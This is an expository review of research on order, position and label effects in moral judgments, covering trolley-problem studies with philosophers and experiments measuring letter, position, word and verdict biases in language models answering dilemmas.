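Most research on case order uses versions of the trolley problem, a dilemma about whether to kill one person to save several. In the version called Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. People tend to judge pushing more harshly, although the number of deaths is the same.

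Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether the order of such cases influences professional philosophers less than other people. It did not. They repeated the test with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), which added a case called Drop, where someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. In both studies, participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from morally good to morally bad. The table shows how many gave both cases in a pair the same rating:

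| Study and respondents | Pair of cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2012, non-academics | Push and Switch | 53% | 68% |
| 2012, academics outside philosophy | Push and Switch | 55% | 71% |
| 2012, philosophers | Push and Switch | 54% | 73% |
| 2015, all respondents | Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| 2015, all respondents | Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
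| 2015, professors specialising in ethics | Either pair | 26% | 56% |
| 2015, other philosophers | Either pair | 42% | 52% |

The ratings came closer together mainly because people judged Switch more harshly after one of the other cases. In 2015, its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, with 7 as the worst possible score.

The change was larger among specialists in ethics than among other philosophers, but chance could explain this difference. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, or who said they already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected than the rest. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the participants to consider other versions of the case and arguments for and against the action, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long and gave both cases the same rating less often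 overall, but the order affected them just as much.

These results matter in philosophy because some philosophers defend using intuitions about cases by arguing that experts have better intuitions than laypeople. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research has confirmed that order affects experts too.

The evidence that case order also changes people's principles is weaker. After rating the cases, participants said whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the earlier difference did not reappear. This may be partly because the second questionnaire used a different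 mix of cases.

Some cases are much more sensitive to order than others. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, gave 50 people in Göttingen five dilemmas in which a railway employee can save three workers by causing one stranger's death. The sequence ran either from a pushing case to a switch case or the other way round, with three intermediate cases that made each step small. Participants rated whether he should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). A separate group of 100 students had each judged a single case:

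| Case | Judged alone | In the sequence starting with Switch | In the sequence starting with Push |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Nearest to Push | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Middle | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Nearest to Switch | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

A majority (68%) agreed with diverting the train when the switch case came first, but only 32% did when it came last. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 also rejected the diversion at the end. Initial approval of the diversion carried over less often, as 11 of the 17 people who gave it later rejected the push.

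Wiegmann and colleagues found the same asymmetry in earlier studies by other researchers. In an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), for example, 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable when they judged it first, and 78% did so after judging the push. The push was acceptable to 46% when judged first and 48% when judged second. The intermediate cases may explain why the effect in Göttingen was so much larger, because nobody there had to move directly from pushing a man to pressing a switch. But the Göttingen experiment did not include a sequence without those cases, so it could not test this explanation.

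Order also affects judgments of the push, though less than judgments of the switch. Among roughly 700 people who rated Push in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, the average rating was 5.5 when Push came first and 5.2 when it came second. This difference was statistically significant, but too small for an experiment with 25 people in each order to detect reliably.

### Why case order does not measure option order

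Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. Someone who forbids the push may settle on a principle such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which also forbids diverting the train in the switch case. People who begin by approving of the diversion may not look for a principle, so they have none to apply to the push. Another explanation is that the push provokes a strong emotion that carries over to later cases and is itself hard to change. The experiment was not designed to decide between these explanations.

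An earlier judgment can also act as a commitment. After saying it is wrong to kill one person to save three, a participant may feel inconsistent approving of it a minute later.

Swapping the order of two printed options gives the respondent no new reason to choose either one. Both versions of the wedding question describe the same friend and dull speech and offer the same two things to say, and the respondent has not yet committed to an answer.

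A case-order effect is much easier to defend as reasonable than recommending honesty only when it is printed first. The push case may draw attention to a serious objection that also applies to the switch case, and a thoughtful person might change her mind because of it. Participants in Göttingen could not revise earlier ratings, so those who saw the push case last could not apply that objection to the switch case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman began by assuming that order should be irrelevant, but they accept that there may be ways to interpret the effects as rational.

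The trolley experiments also used a different measurement. Participants rated one action at a time on a scale, so there were no paired options whose order could be swapped. The share who rated Push and Switch alike rose from 24% to 45%, but this is a change in how people relate two cases, and it can't be compared with a 21-point shift from swapping the order of two options.

Some of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's questions had two options. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disease or a nuclear accident and a riskier one that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 32% chose the riskier programme when the first wording they saw described how many people would be saved, and 79% did when it described how many would die. The order of the wordings also affected the answers, which moved on the second question towards those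 that people usually gave to the first. The safe option was Program A in both wordings, so the experiment could not show whether participants favoured the first option or the letter A.

A researcher could measure both effects by varying the order of the cases and the order of the options independently. Half of the participants would judge the wedding speech before the story of the doctor who lies to a patient, and half after it. Within each half, the honest option would come first for some people and last for others. The difference in answers between the two option orders would give the order shift, and the difference between the two halves would give the effect of case order. This design would also show whether option order has less effect on people who have already taken a position on lying.

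The order of facts in a story can influence moral judgments, even though changing it, like swapping answer options, adds no information. In *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) asked 37 people how much to punish the characters in 64 everyday stories, on a scale from 0 to 6. In one story, a man puts a heavy box on a shelf above a colleague. Participants learnt what he expected to happen either before or after they learnt whether the shelf broke. On average, they gave characters who intended harm 3.86 points of punishment when they read about the intention last and 3.74 when they read about the outcome last. When nobody got hurt, they gave 1.69 points if they learnt this last and 1.86 if they learnt it earlier.

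Both differences are recency effects, and both are small compared with the effect of the intention itself, which raised the average punishment from 0.89 to 3.80. They could still distort a test of option order if the researcher rearranged the story to match the options. For example, if the version of the wedding question that lists the kind lie last also ended its story by saying that your friend has no time to change the speech, either change could explain a rise in support for the lie.

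## Why language models respond to position and labels

When swapping the options changes a language model's choice, the cause may be their position, their labels or both. Experiments on 2023 models suggested that the label was the main cause. Newer models often show smaller effects on exam questions, but their size still depends on the language and form of the prompt.

### From the prompt to the answer

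Suppose a model is asked to answer version 1 of the wedding question with one letter, A for the honest answer or B for the kind lie. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

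In most language models, information can only move forwards through the text. When the honest answer comes first, the model processes it without any information about the kind lie, but can then process the kind lie in comparison with the honest answer. Swapping the options reverses this, so the model performs different computations even though the choice is the same.

At the end of the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. "A" might get 70%, "B" 25%, and other tokens, such as "I" or "It", the remaining 5%. The software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random. If only the content of the options mattered, "B" would get 70% after the options were swapped. If "B" gets only 55%, the order shift for honesty is 70 − 55 = +15 points.

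### Where an irrelevant preference can enter

One reason language models respond to position may be the way attention spreads information. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), a mathematical analysis of the architecture behind most language models, finds two opposing tendencies. Information only moves forwards, so early tokens can influence everything after them, and this advantage builds up over the layers. But many models encode the distance between tokens in a way that weakens the influence of distant ones, which favours recent text. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add that each layer carries forward what a token already contained. In their analysis, the beginning and end of a text often have more influence than the middle.

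These theories offer reasons for both primacy and recency, but they don't predict which effect will be stronger in a question with two short options. They concern position within a whole text, and the question usually comes before the options, so the first option is rarely at the start of the prompt.

Models may also favour a particular letter, whatever option it stands for. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions one possible explanation, that "A" may be more common than "D" in English text. Letter frequency can't be the whole explanation, because some of the models in that study avoided D without favouring A, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, leaned towards C in an earlier experiment.

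Models could also learn the habit from multiple-choice questions whose correct answers are unevenly spread over the letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, considered this but found no consistent preference among models of different sizes from the same family, even though they had learned from the same data. They suspect that the data interact with the size of the model and the details of training. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) reports that, after further training, two models' preferences depended closely on which of several sets of questions they had been trained on.

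Developers also train models to follow instructions and give answers that people like. They often use a reward model to score possible answers, then train the language model to favour those with high scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) moved the correct answer through positions A to D and found that the accuracy of some reward models varied greatly. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 percentage points for one model and between 7.6 and 17.2 points for the other four. A language model trained on such scores could learn to prefer the same positions, though these figures describe only the reward models.

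### The evidence that labels matter more than positions

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on exam and common-sense questions. Moving every correct answer to A raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. This shows that the order matters, but not whether the model was responding to the letter or the position, because moving an answer changed both.

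To separate the two, the researchers shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. In another test, they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option. They measured the preference by calculating how often the model found the correct answer when it was A, when it was B, and so on. The standard deviation of these four percentages is zero if the model does equally well with every letter. The results for GPT-3.5 were as follows:

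| Format | Standard deviation, MMLU exam questions | Standard deviation, ARC science questions | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Letters in the usual order | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% |

Shuffling the letters hardly changed the differences between them in GPT-3.5's results. If the model had favoured only a position, shuffling would have spread that advantage over all four letters and nearly removed the differences. Most of the unevenness disappeared when the researchers removed the letters, although the options still stood in an order. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a preference for certain letters, and that position plays a smaller and less regular part.

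The shuffling test is convincing for GPT-3.5, but the evidence from removing the letters is weaker because removing them also changes the task. The model has to produce a whole option instead of a single letter. For the open models, the researchers also changed the measurement, comparing the length-adjusted probabilities of the complete options instead of the probabilities of "A" and "B". Results varied between models, too. LLaMA-30B and two others still clearly preferred some positions, and in two Llama 2 models the unevenness rose slightly on some tests without the letters. In those two models, the letter and the position may have had opposing effects.

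Most of these questions had four or five options. Zheng and colleagues also made versions with two and three, and removing the letters usually reduced the unevenness in those too. But all the questions had correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how large either effect is in a moral dilemma.

### Why order matters most when the model is uncertain

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, proposed that the order changes the answer mainly when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right. They tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, and searched for the most helpful and most harmful order for each question. The gap between the best and worst accuracy ranged from 13.1 points for GPT-4 to 74.1 points for InstructGPT, both on a test of logical deduction. These gaps are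 much larger than an ordinary change in order would produce, because they chose the order separately for each question.

Their evidence for uncertainty is indirect. The gap was larger on tests where the models made more errors, but this partly follows from how the gap is measured, because a model whose answer changes with the order must be wrong in at least one order. The researchers also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and they answered "yes" for over 94% of the questions that were sensitive to order. This figure is hard to interpret without the one for the other questions.

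There is a better reason to believe the proposal, which follows from a simple model that Zheng and colleagues use. They assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's general preference for the letter, multiplied by its preference for the content of the option:

P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × preference for the option's content

Suppose that a model would choose A 60% of the time if the two options were equally good. The effect on the wedding question then depends on how strongly the content favours honesty:

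| Support for honesty from content alone | Honesty first, as A | Honesty last, as B | Order shift (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 60.0% | 40.0% | +20.0 |
| 70% | 77.8% | 60.9% | +16.9 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 92.7% | +3.9 |

The same preference for A produces a shift of 20 points when the options are evenly matched but only 4 points when the model strongly favours one of them. The swap would change the most probable answer only if content alone gave honesty between 40% and 60% support. Similarly, when Zheng and colleagues removed the estimated letter preference from the models' predictions, the answers that changed were usually ones in which the model had little confidence.

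The table assumes, as an approximation, that the preference for a letter stays the same when the options move. With the letters in their usual order, it also can't distinguish a preference for A from a preference for the first position. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had the same difficulty, because they never separated the letters from the positions. They found that order had the greatest influence when the two strongest options were far apart in the list. GPT-4 tended to favour the earlier of the two and InstructGPT the later. In a question with only two options, the distance between them can't vary.

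### What has changed in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving the correct answer with eight newer models. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst position on English exam questions, for six of them:

| Model | Answers at once | Answers at once, after five examples | Reasons step by step first |
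|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The smallest model was much more affected than the rest, which fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are much less affected. But the effect did not fall steadily with size. When the models answered immediately, the gap was nearly twice as large for Qwen3-235B as for Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-235B has about 30 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The gap was also larger for DeepSeek-V4 than for the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2.

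Step-by-step reasoning had a clearer effect. It reduced the gap in six of the eight models, left it unchanged in GPT-5.2 and increased it in DeepSeek-V3.2. Zheng and colleagues had found only a small improvement when GPT-3.5 reasoned first, with the standard deviation falling from 5.5 to 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed even less of an effect in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering.

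These results may not carry over to moral choices. When a model reasons about an exam question, it can find the correct answer, which removes the uncertainty that lets a preference for a position or label affect its choice. But reasoning about the wedding speech may produce good arguments on both sides and leave the options as evenly matched as before.

A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic, compared with 2.9 in English. The models may be less certain of their answers in some languages, so the same preference for a letter or position would affect those answers more.

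The examples in a prompt can also create a preference. The gap of 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B appeared only when the prompt included five solved questions, and Li and colleagues suggest that it may be partly because some letters were the answer more often than others in those examples. They always kept the letters in alphabetical order, so their results don't show whether newer models respond more to the letter or to the position.

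### Tracing the preference inside open-weight models

Researchers can examine which components of a model push it towards an answer, and then alter them, if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). *Anchored Answers* (2024) did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that consistently chose option A. The study traced much of this preference to particular patterns stored in the feed-forward networks, though some attention heads also contributed. Changing the stored patterns greatly reduced the preference, which is stronger evidence that they cause it than a correlation would be.

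*UniBias* (2024) found feed-forward patterns and attention heads in Llama 2 7B that favoured a particular option whether or not it was correct. It also found a general preference for the label A, which acted in the same direction as a preference for the first position. These studies are consistent with Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that a model can favour a letter whatever the options are, but the models studied were old and fairly small.

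*One Bias After Another* located the directions in the reward models' internal numbers that represent the chosen answer's position, and removed them. In the most affected model, this reduced the standard deviation on mathematics questions from 27.7 to 4.3 points. In another, it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, so this simple correction doesn't work for every model.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied the related problem of prompts that contain a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, restoring eight attention heads to their state without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the errors it caused. Some of these heads attended mainly to the letter that the hint named. The researchers then copied in the corresponding weights from a model that had not yet had instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.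 This barely changed how often the model followed the hint, so instruction tuning probably did not create the behaviour in those heads.

Instruction tuning could still bring out the behaviour. Further training on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing a misleading hint, made a Llama model follow hints in a chat. The experiment did not test the order of the options, and a hint gives the model a letter to follow, whereas the wedding question does not. But it shows that a model can acquire an irrelevant response to letters as a side effect of training unrelated to multiple-choice questions.

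### When the first token and the written answer disagree

According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), one of the most common ways to read a model's choice is to take the option letter with the highest probability at the start of its reply. This method is fast and gives a precise figure, but the model's actual reply may begin with "Sure", a discussion of the question, or a refusal instead of a letter.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the model's most probable letter with its written answer on 414 questions about public issues. The two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B, and in as few as 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explained much of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the "moral scenarios" section of MMLU, but a researcher who looked only at the letters would have recorded a moral judgment for each one.

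Irrelevant features of the prompt also affected the letters more than the written answers. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the 70B model gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers shuffled the options, the written answers were more consistent than the letters in five of the six models. Some of that consistency may come from refusals, which look the same in every order.

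Option order also affects the written answer. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options in exam questions and measured how much the answers varied. On their index, zero means no variation. Gemma 7B's written answers differed from those taken from its letter probabilities 56.8% of the time, and its index was 0.56 for the written answers and 0.87 for the letters. For Mistral 7B, which usually began with the letter as instructed, the index was 0.52 for both.

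In newer tests by Gupta and colleagues, the two readings agreed on 94% to 100% of prompts in five instruction-tuned models. But *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can still disagree completely. Its prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right and allowed only five numbers as answers. In one example, Qwen3-4B was almost certain to begin with "A", the answer to the quoted question, and the five numbers together had a probability of about 5 in a trillion. Standard scoring still produced a forecast, because it ignores every token except the permitted answers and rescales their probabilities to total 100%.

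The same thing could happen with the wedding question. Suppose a model is about to write "It depends", and gives "A" a probability of 0.02% and "B" 0.01%. After rescaling, it appears to favour A by 67% to 33%, although it was about to choose neither. Those probabilities may reflect little more than a preference for the letter A. A researcher can detect the problem by checking how much probability the permitted answers had before rescaling, and by reading what the model writes.

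### How far the human explanations apply

"Primacy" and "recency" describe the same patterns in people and in models, but the causes may be quite different. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models, point out that the difference between how people respond when reading and when listening doesn't transfer directly to a model, which processes text without an interviewer setting the pace.

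Fading memory is also an unlikely cause when the prompt is short. Both options remain available to the model until it answers, and newer models can use information from much longer texts. Li and colleagues put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents, and moving that document changed the accuracy of GPT-5.2 by at most 2.1 points in English. The same model would probably not lose track of the first of two short sentences. In the attention theories, the effect of distance comes from how the model encodes positions rather than from the passing of time, though it may resemble forgetting.

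Language models have no established counterpart to survey respondents' fatigue or their tendency to settle for the first acceptable option. A model that answers with a single letter processes every token of both options before it replies. A model that reasons in writing could in principle stop after finding one good argument, but written reasoning usually made the order matter less on exam questions.

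Order effects tend to be larger for people who find a question difficult and for models that are uncertain. People probably show this pattern because of the effort of answering, but a fixed preference for one answer letter is enough to produce it in a model.

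## Separating position from label, word and verdict in model answers

The form of a moral question may lead a model to favour "no", as well as a particular letter or position. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a tendency towards "no" when they gave realistic moral dilemmas to language models and people. They asked the models either to advise someone or to decide as that person would.

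Their first study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people in the United States on 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and the other nine set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study in more detail.

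If "yes" means acting and "no" means doing nothing, a preference for inaction looks the same as a preference for saying "no". In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and found both tendencies. Most models leaned towards "no", so their advice could reverse when only the wording of the question changed. Cheung and colleagues name GPT-4o as the exception in an earlier version of the abstract. They found the same biases in a third study, with 491 people, which used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum.

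The human participants did not share the bias towards "no", although the wording influenced their answers somewhat. People could still have a small bias, since a shift of about 2 points, the average order effect in the Gallup polls, would be easy to miss.

A fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version with chatbot training showed both biases. The version without it did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training therefore probably introduced the biases in Llama 3.1, but a comparison within one family of models can't show that such training has the same effect in others.

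### Why reversing the question is not enough

Suppose a model answers these two questions about the wedding speech:

- "Should you tell him that it is dull? Answer yes or no."
- "Should you tell him that it is good? Answer yes or no."

If the model answers "no" both times, it has rejected both possible positions, so something other than its view of honesty must have influenced at least one answer. Both answers were a negative verdict, the word "no" and the last option listed, and any of these could have influenced it.

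Two further changes to the question can separate the effects of position, word and verdict. If the model favors the last option, ending the question with "Answer no or yes" should make it answer "yes" more often. If it favors the word "no", it will still answer "no", but the bias should disappear when it has to answer with a letter that stands for yes or no. If it favors the negative verdict, it will keep choosing whichever letter stands for "no".

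Repeating the original question many times can't show whether a model chose an option for its position, its label, the word used or the verdict it expresses. It also reveals little of the variation that a change of wording would produce. Huang asked models to rate the same actions using several equivalent wordings. Chance variation between repeats typically accounted for only about 10% of the differences between wordings.

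### How Huang separated word from position

Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The study used 20 dilemmas, 19 of which use the exact story texts from Cheung and colleagues. Each dilemma has one option based on weighing costs and benefits, such as sacrificing someone to save others, and one that follows a moral rule. The models answered 1,353,104 separate requests, about 90% of them in a format that forced a choice between two answers.

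The main comparisons use at most 18 dilemmas, because several models refused to answer the two about a vet. Those 18 come from only 12 stories, as some stories appear in more than one version. The statistical intervals may be too narrow because they treat the dilemmas as independent. The texts were public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

The basic pair of questions differs in a single word: "Do you APPROVE" a course of action, or "Do you OPPOSE" it? Applied to the wedding speech, "yes" stands for honesty in the first question and "no" stands for it in the second. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model chooses honesty when "yes" stands for it, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" stands for it. Huang combines them in two ways:

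*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

The first figure, *z*, estimates the model's stance. It ranges from −1 if the model never chooses honesty to +1 if it always does, and is 0 if the model chooses both courses equally often. The second, *b*, measures the model's bias. It is 0 if the model's answers depend only on its stance and −1 if the model always says "no".

For example, a model that answers "no" to each question 80% of the time chooses honesty 20% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. Its stance is 0.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 0, and its bias is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model strongly opposes honesty.

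To separate the word from the position, Huang asked both questions with the answers in both orders. A hypothetical model might respond like this:

| Question | Order of the answers | Answer that stands for honesty | Honesty chosen |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Approve of honesty? | Yes or no | "Yes", printed first | 40% |
| Oppose honesty? | Yes or no | "No", printed last | 80% |
| Approve of honesty? | No or yes | "Yes", printed last | 50% |
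| Oppose honesty? | No or yes | "No", printed first | 70% |

With "yes or no", the bias is 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40. With "no or yes", it is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20. In the first order, a pull towards "yes" and a pull towards the first option act in the same direction. In the second, they oppose each other:

*b* with "yes or no" = word term + position term

*b* with "no or yes" = word term − position term

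The word term is therefore the average of the two biases, −0.30, and the position term is half their difference, −0.10. A negative word term means a tendency to choose "no", and a negative position term means a tendency to choose the last option.

The position term turns out to be the order shift on a different scale. Writing out half the difference gives:

position term = ½ [(0.40 − 0.80) − (0.50 − 0.70)]

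= ½ (0.40 + 0.70) − ½ (0.80 + 0.50)

= 0.55 − 0.65 = −0.10

The first bracket in the second line contains the two cases where the honesty answer came first, and the other bracket contains the two where it came last. The model chose honesty 55% of the time when its answer came first and 65% when it came last, an order shift of −10 points. Because the rearrangement works for any four probabilities, the position term always equals the order shift divided by 100.

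### Word and position effects in ten models

The table gives each model's results at the lowest reasoning setting Huang tested, averaged over the dilemmas and 12 wordings of the question. For the two Gemini models, the only setting was high reasoning. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Bias with "yes or no" | Word term | Position term |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
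| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.03 |

If a model answered consistently, its "yes" rates for "approve" and "oppose" would add up to 100%. Sonnet 4.5's rates added up to about 9%, because it said "no" to almost everything. The word term accounted for most of this tendency and was more than three times as large as the position term. Haiku 4.5 had the largest position effect, with an order shift of −33 points.

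The size of the effects in Sonnet 4.5 is uncertain because it often failed to give a readable "yes" or "no". Huang counted a set of four questions only if all four answers were readable, which left 43% of the sets. Whether an answer was readable also depended on the order of the options. When asked whether it opposed the action, Sonnet 4.5 gave a readable answer 98% of the time with "yes or no" and 56% of the time with "no or yes".

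All five Claude models leaned towards the last option, but chance could explain the small shift in Sonnet 5. The two Gemini models leaned slightly towards the first. Their intervals exclude zero, but this is weak evidence because Huang examined 276 contrasts. After a correction for the number of contrasts, neither model had a clear effect of any kind. Chance can't explain the results as a whole, because about 14 of the 276 intervals would exclude zero by chance and 139 did.

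These position effects concern the order of "yes" and "no" at the end of a question. The original wedding question instead lists two courses of action, and their order might affect a model differently.

The size of the effects also depends on the wording of the reversed question. "Do you oppose telling him that it is dull?" is not a perfect opposite of "Do you approve of telling him that it is dull?", since someone with no strong view could reasonably answer "no" to both. Huang doubts that this neutrality explains the models' tendency to answer "no", because they nearly always chose a course of action when they answered in their own words. In addition, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both nearly undecided on almost all the dilemmas, but only Sonnet 4.5 had a large word term.

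Huang then repeated the tests on three models with a full reversal in the style of Cheung and colleagues, similar to changing "Should you tell him that it is dull?" to "Should you tell him that it is good?" The word term became more negative, going from −0.40 to −0.58 in Haiku 4.5 and from −0.70 to −0.85 in Sonnet 4.5. It also appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna, going from −0.03 to −0.29. The bias that Cheung and colleagues reported therefore still occurs in some newer models, even after the two answer orders are balanced.

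### A preference for the verdict

In a yes/no question, "yes" is both a word and the affirmative verdict, so the word term combines both effects. A model could have a word term near zero and still be biased, if a pull towards the affirmative verdict cancels a pull towards the word "no".

Measuring verdict attachment, Huang's term for a model's preference for a verdict, requires the model to answer with a neutral label. One version of the question ended with an instruction to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Huang made seven more by swapping the letters' meanings, their printed order, and the words "approve" and "oppose" in every combination. Averaging over all eight balances out the effects of letter and position, and any remaining preference for answering yes or no is verdict attachment.

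GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in the yes/no questions, but with letters as labels and no reasoning, its verdict attachment was +0.42. Together with its average stance, this implies that it said yes to "Do you approve?" 57% of the time and to "Do you oppose?" 85% of the time. These rates add up to 142%, so it must often have both approved and opposed the same action. It also favored yes when the labels were numerals, plus and minus signs, Chinese words for yes and no, or the phrases "I do" and "I do not". Across these five kinds of label and three reasoning settings, its verdict attachment ranged from +0.16 to +0.42.

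The cancellation explanation assumes that Luna favours the affirmative verdict as strongly when it answers in words as in letters, which may not be true. The instruction to answer "A for yes" also removes the words "yes" and "no" only from the reply, not from the prompt.

The preference mostly disappeared with the full reversal, which is a stronger reason for caution. Verdict attachment in Luna fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals, and neither lower figure differed clearly from zero. Luna may therefore have a specific difficulty with "approve" and "oppose" rather than a general tendency to say yes. For example, it might treat any serious reservation about an action as opposition, even if it would approve of it overall.

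GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 also tended towards the affirmative verdict when they answered with letters (+0.22 and +0.26 without reasoning). In Sonnet 5, the tendency vanished when plus and minus signs replaced the letters. An earlier version of Huang's paper concluded that verdict attachment was close to zero in every leading model it tested, but it covered fewer models and did not include these three.

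### Position effects that change with the label

Changing the labels also changed the position effect, sometimes enough to reverse its direction. The table gives order shifts in percentage points for four Claude models without reasoning:

| Answer labels | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes and no | −33.2 | −12.7 | −3.9 | −9.4 |
| A and B | −14.8 | +1.2 | −22.2 | +8.5 |
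| 1 and 2 | −7.2 | −0.3 | −22.9 | −1.2 |
| Plus and minus signs | −20.3 | +13.2 | +2.3 | +4.2 |
| Chinese words for yes and no | −7.5 | +21.2 | −19.1 | −1.9 |

Sonnet 4.6 favoured the last answer with "yes" and "no" and the first with plus and minus signs, but favoured neither position with letters or numerals. Sonnet 5 was almost unaffected by the order of "yes" and "no", but favoured the last answer by over 20 points with letters and numerals. A researcher who tested only with "yes" and "no" would therefore find a larger position effect in Sonnet 4.6, while one who tested only with letters would find a larger effect in Sonnet 5.

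The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the "yes" and "no" figures average 12 wordings and the others use only one. But the letters and numerals used the same wording and still produced very different label effects in Opus 5. Swapping the meanings of A and B moved its answers by 32 points, while swapping those of 1 and 2 moved them by about 1 point. The letter effect therefore can't come from a general preference for the first symbol in a familiar series. It may reflect how often each letter follows similar text in the training data, one of the explanations for letter preferences discussed earlier.

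### When a small bias only means that the model has decided

The average bias also depends on which dilemmas the researcher chooses. This is because a bias towards answering "no", like the preference for A discussed earlier, changes the answers most when the options are evenly matched.

Huang describes this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns a number of any size into a probability between 0 and 1:

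*p*₊ = σ((θ + *m*) / *s*)

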